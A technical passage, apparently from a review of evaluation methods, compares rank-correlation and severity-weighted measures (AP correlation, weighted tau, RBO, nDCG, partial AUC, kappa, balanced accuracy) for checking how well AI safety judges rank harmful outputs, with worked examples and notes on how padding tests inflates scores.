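Average precision correlation (AP correlation) compares each item only with the items above it. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, designed it to check whether a cheap evaluation of search systems identifies the best ones. At each place i in the model's list, from the second down, C(i) is the number of higher items that the reference also puts above this one. Then

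AP correlation = 2/(n − 1) × (sum of C(i)/(i − 1)) − 1

In Model A's list, action 1 is in fifth place and all four actions above it should be below it, so its share C(i)/(i − 1) is 0. The other eight shares are 1, so the coefficient is 2 × 8/9 − 1 = 0.778. In Model B's list, action 10 is wrongly placed above actions 6 to 9, whose shares are 5/6, 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9. The other five shares are 1, so the coefficient is 0.879.

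Yilmaz and colleagues tested AP correlation on data from TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems. An evaluation that judged only the top document from each system had a tau of 0.733 with the full evaluation. Tau was −0.378 among the ten best systems and 0.955 among the ten worst. AP correlation over the whole list was 0.609, lower than tau, as expected when the errors are near the top.

Vigna's weighted tau keeps every pair but gives it a weight, 1 divided by the rank of one item plus 1 divided by the rank of the other. The coefficient, called the hyperbolic tau below, is the weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the weight of all pairs. With the human ranks as weights, the 45 pairs weigh 26.36 in total. Model A's four discordant pairs weigh 5.28 and Model B's weigh 0.95:

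Model A: 1 − 2 × 5.28/26.36 = 0.599

Model B: 1 − 2 × 0.95/26.36 = 0.928

The hyperbolic tau corrected both misleading results on the Wikipedia rankings. Agreement between closeness and harmonic centrality fell from 0.92 to 0.28, and agreement between PageRank and the count of incoming links rose from 0.75 to 0.95.

Iman and Conover proposed a similar change to Spearman's rho in 1987. They replaced each rank i with its Savage score, 1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n, and computed the ordinary correlation on these scores. In a list of ten, the scores for first and second place differ by 1, while those for ninth and tenth differ by 0.11.

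Rank-biased overlap (RBO) has a different purpose. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, wanted to compare lists that are incomplete or share only some of their items, such as the results of two search engines. If A(d) is the share of items that the top d places of both lists have in common, then

RBO = (1 − p) × (sum of A(d) × p^(d−1) over all depths d)

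The parameter p, between 0 and 1, is the chance that a reader who has looked at one item goes on to the next, so a reader with p = 0.9 looks at ten items on average. Model A's overlap is 0 at depth 1, 1/2 at depth 2, 2/3 at depth 3, 3/4 at depth 4, and complete from depth 5. Model B's overlap is complete except at depths 6 to 9. With p = 0.9, and if the lists agree fully past depth 10, RBO is 0.810 for A and 0.972 for B.

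Discounted cumulative gain, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen introduced for search results, gives each item a gain and divides it by the logarithm of its place in the model's list:

DCG = sum of gain(i)/log₂(i + 1)

Normalised DCG (nDCG) divides DCG by the DCG of the ideal order. The gains can come from ranks, with 10 for action 1 down to 1 for action 10, or from estimates of harm. The last row of the table uses the illustrative harms, from 1,000 down to 1, as the gains.

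| Measure | Model A | Model B | Average for random orderings | Exact reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.822 | 0.822 | 0 | −1 |
| AP correlation | 0.778 | 0.879 | 0 | −1 |
| Hyperbolic tau, human ranks | 0.599 | 0.928 | 0 | −1 |
| Spearman on Savage scores | 0.592 | 0.974 | 0 | −0.777 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.972 | 0.651 | 0.512 |
| nDCG, gains from ranks | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.834 | 0.668 |
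| nDCG, gains from harms | 0.486 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.319 |

Model B's lead ranges from 0.03 to 0.38 across the top-weighted measures that use only ranks. The models don't change, so the size of the lead depends on the weights each measure's designers chose. The hyperbolic tau gives action 1 twice the weight of action 2 and ten times the weight of action 10, but in the illustration, action 1 does ten times the harm of action 2 and a thousand times the harm of action 10. The tau would assign the same weights if all ten actions were trivial or if the first nine were equally deadly.

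nDCG can use severities if someone supplies them, and its verdict on Model A then changes completely. At 0.486, the model does slightly worse than a random ordering. Nearly all the harm comes from action 1, and a random ordering puts that action, on average, where the discount is milder than in fifth place.

*A Head-Weighted Gap-Sensitive Correlation Coefficient* (Gao and Oard, 2015) adds severities to AP correlation in another way. Its coefficient, tau-GAP, weights each comparison by the difference between the two items' reference scores. With the illustrative harms, Model B rises from 0.879 to 0.998 because its errors involve tiny differences. Model A stays at 0.778 because tau-GAP computes a share of correct comparisons for each item, and for action 1 that share is zero however large the differences are. Gao and Oard also point out that tau-GAP assumes a scale on which a difference of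 0.2 matters twice as much as one of 0.1.

### Which list supplies the weights

"The top" can mean the top of the human list or the top of the model's. A person using a search engine sees only the list it produces, so a bad result in first place does more damage than a good one that never appears. In a safety test, the more serious error is usually when the model ranks a severe item far down.

The next table shows the coefficients for three larger errors. In the first, a model ranks the most harmful of ten actions last, and in the second, it ranks the least harmful first. The third is the earlier case in which a model ranked the ten severe answers out of 1,000 below all the others.

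| Coefficient | Most harmful of ten ranked last | Least harmful of ten ranked first | Ten severe of 1,000 ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.960 |
| AP correlation | 0.778 | 0.371 | 0.980 |
| AP correlation, lists swapped | 0.371 | 0.778 | 0.907 |
| Hyperbolic tau, human ranks | 0.171 | 0.717 | 0.212 |
| Hyperbolic tau, model's ranks | 0.717 | 0.171 | 0.977 |
| Hyperbolic tau, average of both | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.595 |
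| Spearman on Savage scores | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.827 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.768 | 0.768 | 0.144 |

AP correlation is even higher than tau for the model that misses all ten severe answers, because the first 990 answers in that model's list are in perfect order and the errors appear only in the last ten places, where the severe answers are. In the list of ten, Model A's AP correlation is 0.778 whether action 1 falls to second place, fifth or last.

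Swapping the lists so that the calculation runs down the human order helps less than one might expect. AP correlation weights each pair by the position of its lower item, so a severe answer that the model places below the 800th answer in the human list adds little to the total, and the coefficient is still 0.907. The hyperbolic tau adds the weights of both items, so a pair that includes the most severe answer always weighs at least 1. Vigna chose addition over multiplication because multiplying would give an exchange of the first and last items almost no weight.

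Both coefficients also have symmetric versions, which average the results from the two lists. Yilmaz and colleagues recommend theirs only when neither list is the reference. Vigna uses the average by default, because there is often no true ranking of web pages. Any symmetric coefficient gives the same score to a missed harm in first place and a false alarm from last place, as the first two columns show. With a human reference, it makes more sense to take the weights from the human list. This penalizes false alarms less, so someone who also wants to avoid blocking harmless answers needs a second measure.

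For nDCG, the gains must come from the human list too. *RankDCG* (Katerenchuk and Rosenberg, 2018) reports nDCG scores of 1.188 and 1.318 in a test on Reddit users, although the ideal order should score 1. Katerenchuk and Rosenberg explain that the algorithms predicted too many high ranks, which can push nDCG above 1 only if the gains came from the predictions.

### How steeply the weights fall

A user must also decide how much more weight to give the top ranks. The table compares Models A and B again under different weights. For tau, the weights come from the human ranks.

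| Weights | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tau, 1/rank (hyperbolic) | 0.599 | 0.928 |
| Tau, 1/rank² (quadratic) | 0.360 | 0.983 |
| RBO, p = 0.5 | 0.318 | 0.996 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.972 |
| RBO, p = 0.98 | 0.959 | 0.990 |

Model A's RBO can look terrible or excellent depending only on p. An RBO reported without its p is therefore nearly useless. Researchers should choose p before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards can make a model look better than it is.

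Vigna tested three rates of decline on the Wikipedia rankings. Logarithmic weights fall so slowly that the results hardly differed from ordinary tau, with a correlation of 0.76 instead of 0.75 between PageRank and the link count. Quadratic weights fall so fast that this correlation was 1.00, as were the link count's correlations with two other sensible scores. Hyperbolic weights fall at a rate between these two. Their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the lower ranks of a long list together keep some influence. The sum of quadratic weights is bounded, and the first few items account for most of it.

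Vigna prefers hyperbolic weights partly because the results matched an inspection of the top 20 pages, but admits that this evidence is anecdotal. The weights also revealed an unexpected correlation of 0.65 between PageRank and closeness, which tau had hidden. Both scores overrate pages in small groups that the main body of Wikipedia doesn't link to. Two rankings can thus agree at the top because they share a mistake, and a model could agree with a systematically biased human reference for the same reason.

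For a safety test, the number of severe items is a better guide to choosing p in RBO than convention is. With p = 0.5, the first four depths carry 94% of the weight, so if ten answers are severe, RBO barely reflects whether the model found the last six. With p = 0.9, the first ten depths carry 65% of the weight.

RBO doesn't apply when people have only marked which answers are severe, without ordering them, but some related measures do. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* collects four rank-biased measures in one software package, covering every combination of an unordered set and a ranking.

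### Ties near the top

Judge models' scores bunch near the top, so ties are common where these coefficients put the most weight. The original form of AP correlation assumes there are no ties. The hyperbolic tau handles ties as tau-b does, but uses weighted counts instead of plain ones.

In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) developed three versions of RBO that differ in what a tie means. The w-variant follows Webber and colleagues in assuming that tied items really share a rank, like athletes who finish level. In the a-variant, a tie means that the true order is unknown, and the score is the average over all ways of breaking the ties. Corsi and Urbano connect this variant with comparisons against a reference. The b-variant also treats ties as missing information but corrects for the loss, and it suits comparisons between two lists of equal standing.

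Suppose a judge gives actions 1, 2 and 3 the same top score and ranks the rest correctly. At depth 1, the w-variant counts all three as present in the judge's list and one in the human list. Its agreement is twice the overlap divided by the total number of items in both lists, 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The a-variant gives 1/3, the chance that a random tie-break puts action 1 first. With p = 0.9, the full score is 0.932 for the w-variant and 0.903 for the a-variant.

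If people had tied the same three actions, an exact copy of their ranking would score 1 on the w-variant but still only 0.903 on the a-variant. The w-variant is therefore the better choice when people tie items because they consider them equally harmful, even though there is a reference ranking.

Many evaluators break ties without noticing, because sorting software leaves tied items in some default order. Corsi and Urbano examined search results submitted to TREC between 2009 and 2014. In rankings with ties, an average of 26% of the documents were tied. A common program orders tied documents by their identification numbers, which inflates RBO because documents tied in both lists then appear in the same order. The inflation could be worse in a safety test. If the data file lists answers from most to least harmful and the software keeps tied answers in file order, a judge that gives every answer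 the same score will reproduce the human ranking and get an RBO of 1.

nDCG has a related problem, because its score changes when tied items swap places in the model's list. Katerenchuk and Rosenberg's alternative, rankDCG, gives each group of items with equal reference scores one gain and one discount. It also rescales the result so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. On the running example it gives 0.895 to Model A and 0.985 to Model B. But rankDCG sets the gains by counting the distinct levels, so scores of 9, 4, 2 and 1 become 4, 3, 2 and 1. That removes the information about severity that made nDCG attractive in the first place.

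### What an unrelated ordering scores

Unrelated orderings have an average correlation of 0, but they average above 0 on RBO and nDCG, as the first table shows. Model A's RBO of 0.810 is well above its hyperbolic tau of 0.599, but a random ordering of ten items gets an RBO of 0.651 on average, so Model A covers only 45% of the distance from random to 1. Much of the RBO baseline comes from assuming full agreement past depth 10, which adds 0.349 to every ordering's score.

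*Standardization of Weighted Ranking Correlation Coefficients* (Lombardo, 2025) shows that some weighted versions of tau and rho don't average zero for random rankings. AP correlation and the hyperbolic tau do, because each calculation takes its weights from only one of the two lists. A random second list agrees with the first on the order of any pair half the time, regardless of the pair's weight.

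The average for random orderings shifts when each item's weight depends on both lists. In one version that Lombardo studies, an item's weight is the average of 1/rank in the two lists, and a pair's weight is the product of its items' weights. If people and the model rank different items first, the two lists always disagree about that pair, and both of its items have large weights. Pairs with large weights are therefore discordant more than half the time, and random orderings of ten items average −0.108. If the weights fall with the square of the rank, the average is −0.366. The 1/rank version gives 0.444 for Model A and 0.961 for Model B.

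Lombardo corrects this with a curve that converts raw scores to standardised ones, keeping −1 and 1 unchanged and giving random orderings an average of zero. A straight line can't meet all these conditions, so Lombardo joins two quadratic curves at the average raw score of random orderings. Their shape depends on that average, how widely the scores of random orderings vary, and how much of that variation lies below the average. A computer can calculate these quantities from every possible ordering for up to ten items, but for longer lists Lombardo estimates them from random samples.

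To show the effect, Lombardo moved one film from one end of a list of 1,382 films to the other and left the rest in order.

| Coefficient | Raw | Standardised |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Weighted tau, 1/rank | 0.755 | 0.762 |
| Weighted tau, 1/(rank + 1)² | 0.266 | 0.772 |

Most of the apparent difference between the two weighted versions came from their different averages. The text describes the last film moving to first place, while the published ranks show the first film moving to last. Either move would give the same scores, since the coefficients are symmetric.

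Standardising never changes which of two models scores higher on lists of the same length, because the curve always rises. It helps researchers compare scores across lists of different lengths or across weighting schemes. It can't supply missing information about severity or determine which list should provide the weights.

### Weighting both ends, or any other region

Sometimes the bottom of a ranking matters too. A team might block the answers that a model ranks as most harmful, publish the ones it ranks as least harmful without review, and send the rest to human reviewers. Ranking errors at either end then matter far more than errors in the middle.

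*Weighting by Tying* (Henzgen and Hüllermeier, 2023) proposes a coefficient for such cases, called scaled gamma. The user assigns each pair of neighbouring places a difference from 0 to 1. The difference between places further apart is found by adding up the differences between neighbouring places along the way, capped at 1. If the successive differences from fourth to seventh place are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, fourth and seventh place count as 0.8 different and 0.2 tied. Each pair of items is then concordant or discordant to a degree that depends on how different the items' places are in both lists. Scaled gamma is Goodman and Kruskal's gamma computed from these degrees.

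With only zeros and ones, the places fall into groups, and places in the same group count as fully tied. The table gives four such groupings for the running example.

| Grouping of places | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| First four separate, last six tied | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| First six tied, last four separate | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| First two and last two separate, middle six tied | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| First four tied, last six tied | 0.875 | 1.00 |

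The second row puts the models in the opposite order from every other top-weighted coefficient, and the third scores them equally again, but neither result is a mistake. If an error at the bottom of the ranking matters as much as one at the top, Models A and B are equally good.

The fourth row corresponds to a filter that blocks four actions, so it counts only whether each action is blocked or allowed. Model A wrongly blocks one action and wrongly allows another. It would get the same 0.875 if the wrongly allowed action were the fourth most harmful instead of the most harmful, so this coefficient doesn't measure severity either.

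Gamma ignores ties, which is appropriate for the artificial ties that the groupings create. Human and model scores may also contain real ties, and Henzgen and Hüllermeier argue that the two kinds should be treated differently.

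## What do measures based on severity add?

Most top-weighted coefficients use only an item's place in a list. Severity-based measures use estimates of how much harm each item does.

Models A and B can be compared again with the actions graded by harm. An action is severe if it does at least 100 units of harm, moderate if it does 10 to 50, and mild if it does less than 10. Two of the ten actions are severe, three are moderate and five are mild. As before, a filter blocks the first four actions in a model's list. Weighted kappa compares grades, so for that measure the first two actions in a model's list count as rated severe, the next three as moderate and the rest as mild.

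| Measure | Question it answers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall on severe items | What share of the severe actions does the filter block? | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Share of total cost caught | What share of all the harm does it prevent? | 0.15 | 0.98 |
| Partial area under the curve | How well does the model separate severe actions from the rest while false alarms are few? | 0.50 | 1.00 |
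| Quadratic weighted kappa | How close are the model's grades to people's, compared with chance? | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | How often is the filter right if severe actions and the rest count equally as groups? | 0.56 | 0.88 |

(The partial area covers cut-offs that flag at most a quarter of the actions that aren't severe.)

All five measures favour Model B, but recall depends on where "severe" begins. If it began at 10 units of harm, five actions would be severe, and the filter would block four of them with either model. Recall would be 0.80 for both, although the action missed with Model A does 1,000 units of harm and the one missed with Model B does 10.

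### Harm caught and false alarms

The first two measures have simple formulas:

recall on severe items = severe items flagged / all severe items

share of cost caught = 1 − (cost of missed items / cost of all items)

*Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (Ferzana, 2026) used both measures to test programs that warn when a robot is about to fail. A simulated robot crossed an arena full of obstacles, and a simple classifier used each second of sensor data to predict whether something would go wrong in the next five seconds. Straying from the route had a weight of 1, a near-miss 5 and a collision 25. Recall on severe items was measured on near-misses and collisions.

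The table compares four versions of the classifier. The plain version gives failures as a group the same weight in training as normal driving, and the next one lowers the alarm threshold. "Fixed weights" gives costlier failures more weight in training. "Adaptive weights" raises those weights further when the robot is moving fast, close to an obstacle or getting noisy sensor readings. The last three columns, calculated from Ferzana's figures, give the total cost of false alarms and missed failures over 1,000 seconds of driving, with each column assuming a different cost per false alarm.

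| Version | Severe recall | Cost caught | False-alarm rate | Total, false alarm = 0.01 | Total, false alarm = 0.1 | Total, false alarm = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.1% | 86.0% | 14.3% | 34 | 46 | 59 |
| Lower threshold | 91.8% | 92.4% | 23.7% | 20 | 40 | 61 |
| Fixed weights | 98.5% | 97.7% | 33.3% | 8 | 36 | 67 |
| Adaptive weights | 99.8% | 99.4% | 49.9% | 6 | 47 | 93 |

The adaptive version is clearly the best if only missed failures count. Weighted by severity, missed failures fell from 1,940 with the plain version to 313 with fixed weights and 82 with adaptive ones. But the adaptive version also raises an alarm in half of all normal driving. It is the best choice if a false alarm is a hundredth as bad as straying from the route. Fixed weights are better at a tenth, and the plain version is better at a fifth. Neither recall nor the severity-weighted share of failures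 caught can show which version is best overall, because neither formula includes false alarms.

When Ferzana set both weighted versions to a false-alarm rate of about 33%, severe recall was 98.6% with adaptive weights and 98.4% with fixed ones. The adaptive weights mostly made the classifier more likely to raise an alarm and hardly improved its ability to tell dangerous moments from safe ones. A rank measure would have been informative here. One such measure, the probability that a random failure scores above a random normal moment, fell slightly from 0.943 in the plain version to 0.934 with fixed weights, while severe recall rose by 13 points.

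The two severity measures give similar figures in this experiment because the robot never collided with anything, and near-misses made up about 83% of the total cost. In a harder simulation with collisions, adaptive weights caught 98.4% of the moments before a collision with a false-alarm rate of 79.9%, while fixed weights caught 96.6% with a false-alarm rate of 41.3%. Ferzana considers fixed weights more practical for most uses.

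### Partial area under the curve

Recall describes a single cut-off, while an ROC curve shows recall at every false-alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random severe item scores above a random item that isn't severe, with ties counting half. AUC is therefore pairwise accuracy restricted to pairs that include exactly one severe item. The model that ranked ten severe answers below 990 others had a pairwise accuracy of 0.98 but an AUC of 0.

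AUC still gives false-alarm rates that nobody would accept the same weight as acceptable ones. Suppose again that ten of 1,000 answers are severe. Model C ranks nine of them first and the tenth last. Model D ranks all ten just below 99 harmless answers. Both have an AUC of 0.9. If a team can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless answers, Model C catches nine severe answers and Model D catches none. If it can tolerate 10%, Model D catches all ten and Model C catches nine.

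The partial area covers only part of the curve. Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues (2020), in *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, give the usual definition, where r(x) is recall at false-alarm rate x:

partial area = ∫ r(x) dx, from x₁ to x₂

Between 0 and 10% false alarms, Model C gets 90% of the largest possible area and Model D gets none. Carrington and colleagues object that the partial area has no defined link to correctly ordered pairs, and propose a version that does. For a range starting at zero, though, the link is simple, and *Exploring Self-Supervised Audio Models for Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection* (2025) uses it to compute the partial area by comparing every abnormal sound with only the top-scoring 10% of normal ones. *pROC*, a package for analysing ROC curves, can also rescale the partial area so that a perfect model gets 1 and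 chance gets 0.5, which would give Model C 0.95 and Model D 0.47.

A team that must avoid misses should choose a different part of the curve. Carrington and colleagues describe a breast cancer detection study that measured performance only where recall was 90% or more, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. A computer did significantly better than radiologists in that region (p = 0.03), but the difference in full AUC wasn't significant (p = 0.21). Measuring only this region would also rank Model D above Model C.

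Safety classifiers can do well overall but badly when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) compared the same classifiers with and without reasoning before they answered. Reasoning generally raised accuracy, but at a false-alarm rate of 1%, one Llama model trained to detect unsafe text caught only 13.8% of it with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed the model's confidence towards 0 or 100% even when the model was wrong, so a strict cut-off can't separate confident false alarms from correct detections. In one example, the probability it gave to a safe text being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned.

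The same study includes an example of rank agreement hiding a difference. Chegini and colleagues measured the model QwQ-32B's confidence both by the probability it gave to the label "unsafe" and by a number between 0 and 100 that it wrote. The two scores had an average Spearman correlation above 0.8. But without reasoning, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probabilities caught 30.6% of unsafe texts and the written numbers caught 10.0%. Ties are a likely cause, since a model that writes only a few different numbers leaves few possible cut-offs.

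These tests treat all unsafe text alike. To measure severity, a researcher would count only severe texts as the ones to catch.

### Weighted kappa

Quadratic weighted kappa is for graded scales. It squares the distance between two grades, so an error of three levels counts nine times as much as an error of one:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

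The chance figure comes from pairing the two raters' grades at random. The measure is the most common in research on automatic essay scoring, according to the review *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025).

Squaring penalises large errors, but it doesn't give extra weight to severe items. Rating a harmless answer catastrophic gets the same penalty as rating a catastrophic answer harmless. Rare items also have little influence. In the earlier study of AI agents, three of the 188 episodes were at level 6. A judge that scored those three at level 4 and made no other errors would have a weighted kappa of 0.99. If it scored them at level 0, meaning no harm, weighted kappa would still be 0.93.

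Computing kappa separately for each kind of judgment shows how agreement varies between them. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), people and language models rated online comments on ten questions related to hate speech. The overall scores from people and models had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 across 5,990 comments. Weighted kappa between the models and the median human ranged from 0.92 on respect to 0.70 on whether a comment was hate speech, and was 0.79 on genocide. Genocide was the only question on which the models agreed with each other less than people agreed with each other, although agreement statistics can fall just because a category is rare.

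### Balanced accuracy

Balanced accuracy avoids that problem by averaging two rates:

balanced accuracy = (recall on severe items + share of other items correctly passed) / 2

The small judge model that matched none of 11 risk labels had an accuracy of 72% but a balanced accuracy of 45%. Labelling everything safe would give a balanced accuracy of 50%.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for choosing judge models. It compares two judges on 1,000 answers, 83 of which break a rule.

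| | More sensitive judge | Less sensitive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Violations missed | 20 | 36 |
| False alarms | 133 | 69 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81% | 75% |

Their argument is about comparing models. If a share x of a chatbot's answers break the rule, a judge will report a rate of

recall × x + false-alarm rate × (1 − x)

The measured difference between two chatbots is therefore the true difference multiplied by (recall − false-alarm rate), which equals (2 × balanced accuracy − 1). If the true rates differ by 10 percentage points, the measured difference will be about 6.1 points with the more sensitive judge and about 4.9 with the other. This assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates for every chatbot, which may not hold if it favours answers from its own model family.

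Balanced accuracy also has an implicit severity weight. With 83 violations and 917 other answers, one miss lowers it as much as about 11 false alarms do. If only 1% of answers broke the rule, one miss would count as much as 99 false alarms. This weight depends on how rare violations are in the test, not on how much harm they do. Collot and colleagues acknowledge that safety teams may need very high recall regardless of balanced accuracy.

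### Reporting how bad the failures are

A developer can also report how severe a model's failures are, along with how often it fails. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) reports both for GPT-5. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as safety rules allow, whereas earlier models were trained either to comply or to refuse. Another model graded the harm of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high.

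On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older model o3. How often a model gives such harmful answers also depends on how often its answers are unsafe. If o3 had answered unsafely 10% of the time and GPT-5 Thinking 30%, both would have given a moderately or highly harmful answer to about 4% of prompts. GPT-5 Thinking was actually unsafe less often than o3, so the improvement was larger than the two percentages suggest.

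The failure rate and the severity of failures can also move in opposite directions. In a more controlled comparison, the new training slightly raised the rate of unsafe answers to malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, which looks like a setback on its own. But Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, because unsafe answers to malicious prompts in general became less severe.

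The harm scale is ambiguous because it combines severity with likelihood. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, an answer that could contribute to a catastrophe but is extremely unlikely to do so fits both the "negligible" and "high" grades. But human reviewers, who used their own judgment rather than OpenAI's policy, provide some independent support. They rated half as many answers clearly unsafe for GPT-5 as for o3.

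Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, applied a similar idea to factual errors, which judge models scored from 0 (correct) to 4 (fabricated). DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of questions wrong. Among their more serious errors, the number fell by a factor of about 4.5 per point of severity for DeepSeek and 13 for Ministral. A plain count of severe errors would be easier to trust than this rate of decline. The rate was nearly unrelated to the share of errors that scored 3 or more, and merging the nine severity levels into five almost completely changed the models' ranking.

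### Severe items are few

Suppose a model catches all of 30 severe test cases. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^30. That is at least 5% for any miss rate up to about 9.5%, so the test can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model misses nearly one severe case in ten. In general, with n cases and no misses, the upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

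or roughly 3/n. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss, or 473 if the model misses one. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes 2,995 without a miss. If one answer in a thousand is severe, a random sample would need about 299,000 answers to contain 299 severe ones, which is why researchers usually write or search for severe cases deliberately.

Showing that a judge's miss rate is high takes far less data than showing that it is low. If a judge misses all three severe cases it is tested on, its true miss rate is at least 37% at the same confidence, provided the labels are right.

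Reworded versions of a case add less information than the same number of independent cases. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested medical advice from AI systems on 1,100 tasks, made up of 100 patient cases and ten variants of each. Results on versions of the same case correlated at 0.5 to 0.85. After the standard correction for clustering, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones.

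### Choosing the weights

Weights may make little difference even when a researcher takes care over them. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a system that answers questions about British building rules. Each of 150 questions had a weight of 3 for life safety, 2 for compliance or 1 for general matters. The weighted error rate is the total weight of the wrongly answered questions divided by the total weight of all questions. Weighting can therefore multiply the error rate by at most

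largest weight / average weight = 3 / (386/150) = 1.166

Weighting by severity could have raised the error rate by at most about 17%, even if every error had concerned life safety. It changed the rate by about 4%, which was within the margin of error for most runs. The weights had so little effect because 93 of the 150 questions had the top weight. If ten of 1,000 items had a weight of 24 and the rest a weight of 1, weighting could raise the error rate almost twentyfold, but those ten items would carry about a fifth of the total weight.

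Measures differ widely in how much more weight they give severe errors than mild ones. *HALF* (2025), a test of fairness in language models, weights severe, moderate and mild harms 3:2:1, while Wu and colleagues weight them 24:8:1. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), which tests voice assistants, gives a threat to life ten times the weight of poor service. Ferzana counts a collision as equal to 25 route deviations. One severe error is therefore better than ten mild ones under *HALF*'s weights, equally bad under those in *Almost Human*, and worse under the other two.

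The choice also changes the result for Models A and B. The table shows the share of total severity that the filter catches, with each action weighted by its grade.

| Weights (mild : moderate : severe) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1:2:3 | 53% | 59% |
| 1:8:24 | 62% | 83% |
| 1:5:25 | 57% | 86% |
| The harms themselves | 15% | 98% |

A three-grade scale can't show that the worst action does ten times as much harm as the second worst, so even steep weights greatly understate Model A's error.

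Wu and colleagues chose their weights by searching for values that kept the ranking of AI systems stable. That stability isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. They also report a measure that doesn't depend on the weights, the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across models.

People often disagree about severity. When someone rated the building questions again without seeing the original weights, the two sets matched on 91 of 150 questions, with a kappa of 0.226. Giving every question the top weight would have matched 93. Wu and colleagues had three physicians rate each possible action and counted an error as severe only if all three agreed. This rule prevents one alarmed rater from deciding the result, but it also misses some severe errors. If each physician recognises a severe error 90% of the time, independently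 of the others, all three will agree on only 73% of them, while at least two will agree on 97%. For a safety test, it seems better to require two votes out of three and report the disputed items separately.

Experts can only partly settle how severe an error is. Physicians can judge what a wrong dose is likely to do, but how many minor injuries are as bad as one death is a question of values, and the people at risk should have at least as much say in it as physicians. Severity also depends on the setting. *HALF* would move translation to its severe group if the text were a medical consent form or an asylum application. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates the likelihood of harm to a particular user separately from its severity, since advice to take on a large debt is much more dangerous for someone with no income.

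Researchers can sometimes avoid choosing a weight by calculating the one at which their conclusion would change. In Collot and colleagues' example, the more sensitive judge misses 16 fewer violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is the better choice for anyone who thinks a miss is worse than four false alarms. Someone who thinks a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore agree on the judge with someone who thinks it is 1,000 times as bad. This method is harder to apply when the results are close. In the test of voice assistants, the middle of the ranking changed when the researchers counted only unsafe actions, or treated passing a call to a human as half an error.

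## How can these scores be gamed?

Many of the errors described so far inflate an agreement score by accident. People can also inflate a score on purpose, and training can do it without anyone intending to. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the original form of Goodhart's law, economist Charles Goodhart's warning that a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it for control.

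Models with better judgment tend to have higher rank agreement, as measured by tau. This pattern can hold as long as nobody chooses test items, models or training methods for their effect on tau. But there are other ways to raise tau, and improving a model's judgment often takes the most effort.

### Padding the test with easy items

Whoever runs a test chooses its items, and easy items raise the score. Model A, which puts the most harmful of ten actions in fifth place, has four discordant pairs out of 45. Suppose the evaluator adds 90 trivial actions that do almost no harm, and the model ranks them all correctly below the original ten. It still has four discordant pairs, but now out of 4,950:

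tau = (4,946 − 4)/4,950 = 0.998

| Measure for Model A | Ten actions | 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| AP correlation | 0.778 | 0.980 |
| Hyperbolic tau, human ranks | 0.599 | 0.979 |
| AUC, severe actions against the rest | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| nDCG, gains from harms | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| Recall on severe actions, four blocked | 0.50 | 0.50 |

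Weighting the top of the list gives limited protection against padding, because AP correlation and the hyperbolic tau both divide by a total that grows with the list. RBO stays the same when the padding is at the bottom, but if the evaluator adds ten obvious atrocities at the top and the model ranks them correctly, RBO rises from 0.810 to 0.990.

Padding can also be accidental. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) tested whether synthetic data can rank automatic metrics as human judgments do. The two rankings agreed closely on Czech–Ukrainian translation, partly because ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, was easy to place. Its default software discards Cyrillic letters, so it did very badly on Ukrainian.

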